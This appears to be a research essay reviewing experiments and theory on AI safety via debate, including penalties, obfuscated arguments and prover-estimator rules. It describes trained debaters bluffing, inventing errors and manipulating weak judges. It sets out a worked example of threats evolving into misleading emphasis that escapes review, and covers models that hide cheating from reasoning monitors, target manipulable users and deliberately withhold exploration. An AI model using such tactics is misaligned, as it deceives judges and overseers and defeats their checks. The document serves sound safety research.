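The word-limit penalty stops Alice's and Bob's rewards from adding up to one, because Alice doesn't receive what Bob loses. If the votes give Bob 0.75 and Alice 0.25, and Bob loses 0.1 for excess words, the total is 0.9. Kenton and colleagues describe the game as constant-sum and don't discuss how the penalties change it.

Here the change is probably harmless, because Bob can avoid the whole deduction by writing less and so has no reason to trade favours with Alice.

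If the length of Bob's critique didn't depend on Alice's solution, adding the deduction from his reward to hers wouldn't affect her choices, because she would receive the same amount whatever she wrote. The game would therefore have the same equilibria with or without this transfer, and with it the game is constant-sum. In reality, some solutions take longer to criticise than others, so the transfer would reward Alice for writing solutions that tempt Bob to exceed the limit. For this penalty, it seems better to give the deduction to nobody.

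Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary debates, and those debates did about as well as the judge alone or worse. This slightly favours a strict contest, though preliminary runs can fail for many reasons.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test a judge that can't solve the problems itself, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the MCC held up best when Alice could rebut Bob's critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The rebuttal nearly brought accuracy back to the level the normal judge reached with a critique alone, though it had given the normal judge no advantage in preliminary runs.

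The debaters behaved worse than these results suggest. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice had a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but Alice began using bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob.

A program that checks accusers' quotations against the transcript could also catch Bob's invented ones. It wouldn't catch the claim that Alice had misread the problem. Somebody would have to read the problem to check that.

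### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether rewards could override an explicit instruction to misbehave. They told Alice to solve each problem correctly in private, then present a wrong answer with a subtle error in the reasoning. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told Bob to cause a wrong verdict by defending her wrong solutions and attacking her correct ones.

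At first Alice followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, sometimes so clumsily that she mentioned it in her solution. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Her accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but peaked at a similar level. The researchers think she found it easier to win by being right than by misleading the judge.

Bob, however, kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge kept believing him. The difference seems to be that Alice lost votes by following her instruction, so training removed that misbehaviour, while Bob won votes by following the part of his that told him to attack correct solutions. To change Bob's behaviour, a penalty would presumably have to make invented errors lose him votes, and a judge who believes those errors can't impose one.

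Instructions to be honest also lost their effect during training. When prompted to confirm correct solutions, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. By then he picked at trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, as much as when he was prompted to give the strongest evidence against Alice. So an instruction forbidding threats would probably soon stop working if threats won debates.

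Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are fairly mild. A model told to mislead has no goal of its own to protect, but training might not remove a goal that a model had already learned.

The researchers accept some lying from Bob because they intend to keep only Alice's first response after training. In the summary, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, although they admit he fell short of that ideal. But both roles use the same weights, so discarding Bob's critiques doesn't remove what the model learned by writing them. This may not matter much for capital letters, but it would matter more if the model had learned in Bob's role that threats work.

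### Why another critic learned spurious objections

In a similar experiment reported in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

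In runs with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Although the published curves come from a single random seed, this is a concrete case of a trained debater exploiting the last-turn advantage, which designers have worried about since the early papers on debate.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the model that Wells and colleagues used. The model had largely mastered the dataset before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words). Easy problems could well encourage spurious criticism. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic can point to a real error in only one debate out of ten and has to invent an objection to win the others. In the DeepMind runs, at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong,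 so critics could win more often by finding real errors. The explanation also fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge, since easy problems leave the critic less room to outperform the judge.

Wells and colleagues instead blamed the rules of their game: the critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it had the last word. The main DeepMind runs had the same two rules, so the rules can't explain why the results differed, though they may explain why both critics nitpicked.

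The judge and the word limit probably account for most of the difference. Without the limit, the DeepMind critic also dominated the game, and with a weakened judge it bluffed successfully too. The experiment by Wells and colleagues used a small model as the judge and allowed turns several times longer than 150 words. When they used a stronger judge, the same behaviour appeared more slowly. This is only an inference from comparing the two projects, since nobody has swapped the judges or the limits while keeping everything else the same.

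Wells and colleagues proposed penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer could show that a critique was spurious. They also suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They hadn't tested either idea, and they worried that fixing one failure would only reveal a subtler one. A judge who believes a spurious critique may also reject the proposer's complaint about it, in which case the critic would escape the penalty.

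On problems with known answers, a developer could penalise the critic for attacking any correct solution, whatever the judge decides. The DeepMind researchers tried something close to this by rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it fairly well. He could evidently recognise a correct solution, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

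### Selecting the best of many attempts

Training runs like these are expensive and hard to interpret. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper approach called best-of-n, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes many answers, the judge scores each one, and the researchers look at which score highest. In a pool of 50 answers, a single random draw picks the top-scoring one 2% of the time. Drawing ten times (with replacement) and keeping the best raises that to 18%, so selection favors answers the judge scores highly, much as training would.

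In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The researchers chose 28 problems that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time, covering programming, formal proofs and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised their win rate but made them correct less often. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where Sonnet gained more from extra thinking than from debate. According to a follow-up comment on the study, most of the benefit came from averaging over many critiques,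 and little came from choosing the harshest.

This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Both findings could be right, because choosing the best of ten or twenty answers is mild pressure compared with a full training run, and Alice may need much longer to find the blind spots that a fixed critic shares with the judge. Arcadia Alignment says that improving the critic might show a benefit with harder problems or stronger selection. With 28 problems, a modest benefit could also be hard to distinguish from noise.

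Best-of-n is also a poor way to look for threats. If a model writes a threat in one critique out of 10,000, a pool of 50 critiques has a 0.5% chance of containing one. Training could reinforce the threat after its first success and make it common. Training could also carry a trick from one problem to the next, while best-of-n starts afresh on each problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest a judge may make the same exploitable mistakes on every problem.

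One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how difficult it would be to penalise false criticism. A program used a wrong formula to compute the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Two critiques tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, where it gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6 and said the formula had matched by accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The other said the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

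The correct answer is 5, since the walker takes one step to reach one neighbour and four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique was therefore right about the program but gave the wrong number. A rule that penalised every false statement would have penalised this critic, even though it led the judge to the correct verdict. A rule that penalised only critiques of correct solutions would not have, but it would also ignore any dishonest argument for the correct verdict.

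### Earlier and smaller training runs

The first clear success in training debaters came in 2024, without a specific penalty for any tactic. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about stories that the judge could see only through quotations. Training compared pairs of speeches for the same side and favoured the one that left the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, but it didn't rise when the researchers trained a single consultant with no opponent.

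They also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the reward. Under that rule, a fall from 10% to 1% lowers the reward as much as a fall from 100% to 10%, so hopeless defeats are punished much more severely than under plain confidence. A debater trained this way won 41% of its debates against one trained on plain confidence. This suggests that a steeper punishment for losing won't necessarily produce a better debater, though the experiment didn't directly test fines.

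Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals mattered. Single-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, produced verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. Training seems to have helped mostly by teaching the debaters to quote more of the story. That is a problem for the idea that a rival deters threats by exposing them, because it depends on the judge taking notice of what one debater says about the other. The DeepMind results suggest that more capable debaters may do better.

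A more recent attempt made very little progress. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, in which one model (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims and another (the estimator) gives each a probability of being true. They used questions about long stories and tried Llama models with 1 billion parameters, then 3 billion and 8 billion. Two stronger commercial models supplied the correct labels.

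The estimator's training used a penalty called the Brier score. If the estimator gives a claim probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the claim is true and p² when it's false. A probability of 0.5 always brings a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 brings 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it's false. The penalty should push the estimator towards well-calibrated probabilities, but its accuracy wavered around 60% without a clear upward trend. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, it still gave every claim a probability close to 0.5. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed.

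Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't reliably translate into behaviour a model can learn, and they argue that the cause is structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for a structural cause is weak, because the models were small, the debates were short, the labels were noisy, and the prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Their abstract also describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit much. The study gives stronger evidence that a model can learn nothing from a penalty than that it learns the wrong thing.

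Guan and Hou's measurements also revealed a loophole. In test runs without any training, a few debates received a Brier penalty of exactly zero, which would normally mean perfect predictions, because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. They trained the estimator directly on the correct labels, which limits the danger. But if a developer used such a score as a reward for reinforcement learning, a model could avoid every deduction by never giving a valid answer. The DeepMind team's −1 for invalid output prevents this by penalising an invalid answer more than an inaccurate one.

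## How penalties can teach concealment

A debater can avoid a penalty for threats by making threats that reviewers miss, just as an estimator can exploit a gap in its scoring program by never giving a valid probability. Training makes a tactic rarer if the tactic lowers the reward, but a threat lowers the reward only when somebody flags it. The penalty therefore favours any turn that nobody flags, whether the debater has stopped pressuring the judge or has made the pressure harder to see.

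### From an open threat to a misleading emphasis

In the boiler debate, where Bob argues against the maintenance plan, his pressure on the judge might change like this over the course of training:

| Version | What Bob writes | Rule it breaks | Rules it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | "Rule for Alice, and I'll publish your emails." | No harm in return for a verdict | No false statements (if he has the emails) |
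| Hint | "After an explosion, investigators go through the emails of whoever approved the restart." | No irrelevant appeals to the judge's personal interests | No harm in return for a verdict; no false statements |
| Misleading emphasis | "The three worst explosions of the past decade all followed a restart that an engineer had approved." | None, unless he evades a question about it | All of the above |

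Even if the last sentence is true, it gives no reason to think this restart is dangerous, because engineers also approved the thousands of restarts that went well. It doesn't mention the judge, but someone about to approve a restart may well feel accused. Alice can ask how many approved restarts ended in an explosion, and Bob has to answer. He can say "very few" without breaking any rule, but some of the impression may remain.

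Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the same difficulty in debates between people. A dishonest debater made only correct claims that together suggested something false, and the rules required the honest debater to pick one claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. Alice could choose that question and argue that Bob's three explosions don't support his conclusion. This helps her win the debate, but it doesn't show that Bob broke a rule, so he wouldn't be fined.

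Made-up numbers can illustrate where training would push Bob. He gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If one of his turns is flagged, he loses the debate and is also fined 2.

| Bob's turn | Wins if nobody flags it | Reviewers flag it | Average reward without penalties | Average reward with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 30% | 0% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Open threat | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | −2.62 |
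| Hint | 70% | 30% | 0.4 | −0.62 |
| Misleading emphasis | 50% | 2% | 0 | −0.06 |

With the penalty, honest argument works better for the debater than threats or hints, as the designer intended, but misleading emphasis now works better than all three.

Early results could be deceptive. Suppose Bob starts out honest in 90% of debates, with 5% threats, 4% hints and 1% misleading emphasis. His average reward is then about −0.52. Honest argument earns more than that, so training at first makes it more common while the threats disappear. A developer who checked at this point would conclude that the penalty had taught Bob restraint. But misleading emphasis earns more than honest argument, so its share grows faster and it eventually replaces most of the honest argument.

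A bigger fine doesn't help much, because it would have to exceed 19 to make honest argument the better choice. If reviewers also flag 2% of honest turns, which seems likely when misleading emphasis looks so similar to honest argument, no fine is large enough, because Bob would be fined equally often either way. Raising his chance of winning honestly works better. If he could win half his debates honestly, honest argument would average 0 and beat misleading emphasis even with a fine of 2. So concealment, like open threats, is mostly a problem with debaters who expect to lose.

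### Evidence from outside debate

In 2025, OpenAI researchers saw a model learn to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and caught 95% of cheats of the most general kind, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

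The researchers then made this monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more of it, the model stopped writing about its plans to cheat but still cheated at a significant rate, and the cheating still earned reward. Developers who check a debater's private reasoning for manipulation should therefore probably use what they find for measurement and keep it out of the reward.

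In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chat models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An audit of a few dozen ordinary conversations could easily have missed this. Adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

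*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators, who had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Training the model on human approval made it no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. The training included no penalty for misleading evaluators, so the study isn't evidence about penalties. It does show that ordinary training can lead a model to make errors that people don't notice, and a penalty doesn't deter those errors.

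Training against bad behaviour can also make models seem more restrained than they are. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about written rules against covert action. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

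*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models that learned to cheat in slightly misconfigured coding tasks later acted dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to coding. If rewarding manipulation that escapes review has a similar effect, the harm could extend well beyond the debates.

None of these experiments involved threats. They are good evidence that models can learn to avoid detection, and weaker evidence that a debater under penalties would do so. The size of the effect probably depends on how much more reward the debater gets from the hidden tactic than from an honest turn.

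### A flaw that nobody can locate

A debater can sometimes mislead the judge with an argument in which no one can show any statement to be false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

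A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test can show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which claim to attack, she could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until she had factored the number.

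Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is unusually hard. The physics puzzles in their experiments were more worrying. They believed that they could build an obfuscated argument for every one of them, using roughly this recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong.
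3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Do the same for the subclaim, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, about half of these subclaims will be false. After 20 of them, the debater has around ten false claims, which is plenty to support a false conclusion. It may not know which ones are false.

The debater knows the conclusion is wrong, so this is deception, but a rule against deception is hard to enforce here. Someone would first have to establish that the conclusion is false, which is what the debate is supposed to settle. The individual steps needn't contain a lie either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the debater can be 99.9% sure of each step and say so. A rule against false statements also covers the flawed step, but a judge who checks one random step will find it in only 0.1% of debates. To deter a debater who would otherwise lose, the fine would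 have to exceed 1,998. An honest debater who made one mistake in a long argument would risk the same fine.

Banning long arguments would exclude too many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments about their puzzles, and each already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded. To favour the honest side on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they considered unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, so the argument has to be either small or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong.

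They also noticed that the usual reward encourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one says 99.99% and looks better 98% of the time. To correct this, they scored probabilities by how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it's false, an average loss of about 0.09. Under this rule, a debater does best by stating the probability it believes.

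### How prover-estimator debate works

Probabilities are also central to prover-estimator debate, a set of rules that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In slightly simplified form, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true, and Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
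2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a figure for the claim above them. If it differs from his earlier estimate, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob gets the opposite reward.
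5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. The amounts at stake grow every round.
6. In the last round, the judge's ruling takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%, while also saying that they can't all be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Once the debate has settled that subclaim, she gains 0.1 if it's true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it's false. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said that 90% was too high, so she can't profit from the flaw even though Bob never finds it.

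Suppose Alice's answer is right and Bob dishonestly gives it 10%. She says that his estimate is too low and picks the subclaim where he is furthest from the truth. If he raises his estimates in a later round, they no longer match his earlier ones, and he loses the difference to her. If he never raises them, his loss comes when the judge eventually rules that the last claim is true. Because later rounds count for more, Alice's gain outweighs anything she lost in earlier rounds.

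Unlike a fine, this approach doesn't require anyone to establish that Alice did anything wrong, because obfuscation no longer benefits her. A similar approach for manipulation that breaks no rule would be very useful.

But the proof depends on several assumptions, the most restrictive of which is stability. A step is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If it needs all 30 subclaims to be true, ρ is 30, because any single error overturns it.

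An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the judge must be right about the final one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to guarantee that a truthful Alice can win. Without a stable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but an honest Bob can still limit a dishonest Alice's reward. The rules are therefore cautious, but they reject some good arguments.

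The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with an individual lie. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds the best response, whereas ordinary self-play changes both strategies at once.

How much work Bob has to do is another concern. The proof allows him somewhat more computation than Alice, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For three subclaims that is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that nobody could run, since each step of it uses the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, without showing that training would find him. (The small training attempt by Guan and Hou made very little progress.)

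A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of the later co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. The mathematics is probably sounder now, but the error shows that proofs about debate can be wrong.

None of this protects a judge from threats, because the proof treats the judge's ruling as the truth. Suppose a phrase always makes the judge accept the claim containing it. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can steer the debate towards a false one that contains the phrase. Bob then loses at the ruling if he estimates the truth, and if he predicts the ruling instead, he may lose because his figures no longer fit his earlier estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors and information hidden in subclaims as open problems.

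### What the October 2026 protocol adds

Li, Xun and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, published simpler rules in October 2026. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer on each. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that one, until a person checks the last claim directly.

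Suppose Alice says that a majority of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption. If she claims that 66 do, but most don't, she must have wrongly counted at least 17 of those 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of finding a wrongly counted paper. If she claims that only 50 do, one wrongly counted paper would overturn the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

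The general method gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors big enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Bob looks for the weights with the smallest sum, and that sum is the argument's sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, and the sum is 50. If the limit, ρ, is 4, the first argument passes and the second fails. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of choosing a wrong one. The limit ρ measures the same thing as stability in the earlier rules.

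Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 1 in 64. At that rate, a developer would need about 290 debates on the same question for a 99% chance of catching the lie. Checking every branch would mean checking almost a million claims (99³).

The new rules work for the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate but give stronger guarantees. The guarantees hold for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not know which of them are false. Li, Xun and colleagues ran no experiments, but they also prove that no rules of this type can find errors with substantially fewer checks, as long as the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it.

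Penalties can target excessive sensitivity because Bob can calculate and demonstrate it. This makes one kind of obfuscation a checkable violation, much like exceeding a word limit. The rules also suit large fines unusually well. With a 1-in-64 chance of detection, a fine of more than 126 would deter even a debater with no honest chance of winning. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so in theory she would never be fined. But if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, fines would reduce her payoff by an average of about 1.3 per debate, more than half the difference between winning and losing.

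Honest arguments about safety may often fail the sensitivity test too. If a boiler is safe only when all 30 of its critical parts are sound, the argument has a sensitivity of 30. To pass the test, Alice would need evidence about the whole boiler, such as many independent test runs. Her conclusion would then be wrong only if most of those runs were misleading. Li, Xun and colleagues find it natural to be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many fuzzy human judgments all being right. That seems fair, but engineers can't always avoid such conclusions.

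### Tactics that never appear in training

All these rules apply to what debaters do in training. A system that never makes a threat during training is never penalized for one, so the penalty has no effect on whether it would make one later. Its transcripts would look exactly like those of a system with no inclination to threaten anyone.

A tactic may be missing because it's so rare that the model never happens to try it, or because the model deliberately avoids it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want to rule this out with exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They prefer this to looking for hidden plans because the amount of reward a model has missed is easier to define than scheming.

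Besides further training of one debater against a fixed opponent, they suggest:

- training a separate model to predict how much reward unexplored tactics would bring;
- taking the best of many attempts by a trusted model, to see how much reward a debater should be able to find;
- analysing the model's internals to judge whether training stopped because it had found the best strategy or because it had stopped exploring;
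- testing whether some additional training data would change the model's reward by a surprisingly large amount;
- building models that deliberately hold back, and seeing which methods make them stop.

They say that nobody yet knows how to make any of these robust.

Exploration guarantees are also awkward to apply to threats. If judges reliably punish threats, a model that avoids them gives up no reward, so the guarantee can hold. If judges tend to give in, the model gives up a large reward by avoiding threats, and a developer who pushes it to explore more will teach it to threaten. Buhl and colleagues note more generally that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve the outcome when the reward function is bad. The guarantee is therefore useful only once judges reliably punish threats.

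One critic objected that their proposal needs a universal solution to exploration hacking. For example, an AI might know a password that people could check once they had it, but that random exploration would almost never produce. The critic argued that getting the AI to reveal everything of that kind is almost as hard as aligning it in the first place. This is a strong objection to any claim that covers the worst case. It matters less for threats, since an open threat is easy to write and a trusted model could probably produce one on request.

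### Honesty or a tug-of-war over the judge

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It depends on four claims: training brings the debaters close to the best possible play, the best possible play is mostly honest, the debaters' behaviour does not get much worse in use, and the remaining errors do not add up to a disaster.

To support the third claim, developers would keep training the agent with debates while it is in use. Buhl and colleagues say that this leaves the agent with only the harmful actions that debate doesn't catch, through the same selection effect that favours Bob's misleading emphasis. They therefore assume the worst about every remaining error. The fourth claim then requires that serious harm would take more bad actions than the agent is likely to get away with.

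Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage would take ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 20,000. But if one misleading phrase works on the judge every time, the errors won't be independent, and the chance could be far higher. Regularly resetting the agent's computers, as Buhl and colleagues propose, makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its actions but wouldn't stop it from using the same phrase again.

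They also want repeated debates about each finished research paper, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. They concede in a footnote that these debates might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper should help somewhat, they think, but errors that look harmless individually may need other methods. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In the boiler debate, Alice could use such a rule to block any mention of what happened to engineers after an accident.

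Readers disputed the claim about honesty when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posted a version of the sketch on a forum in May 2025. One commenter found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". The commenter also doubted that much time would pass between the arrival of AI systems capable enough to help and the arrival of ones far beyond human ability. Another worried that, even during training, unfamiliar questions could confuse a human judge in a way that might look as if a debater had "jailbroken" them.

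One of the sketch's authors replied that they were also "pretty unsure" whether debaters would converge to honesty, and wanted to see what happened as language models got better at debate. They thought honesty had a better chance in recursive debate, where each round examines one smaller claim. A debater can then lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move, and can't bury it among other claims.

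That is a good answer to tactics that depend on one bad claim. It's much less convincing for Bob's sentence about approved restarts, where every claim holds up when checked and the fault lies in what he chose to mention. The extra question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round would let Alice raise this, but only if she noticed the problem, and the judge would still have to understand her objection. The training experiments since 2025 partly support both sides of the exchange. In the DeepMind runs, Alice mostly learned to solve the problems, while Bob, facing a weak judge, learned to bluff.
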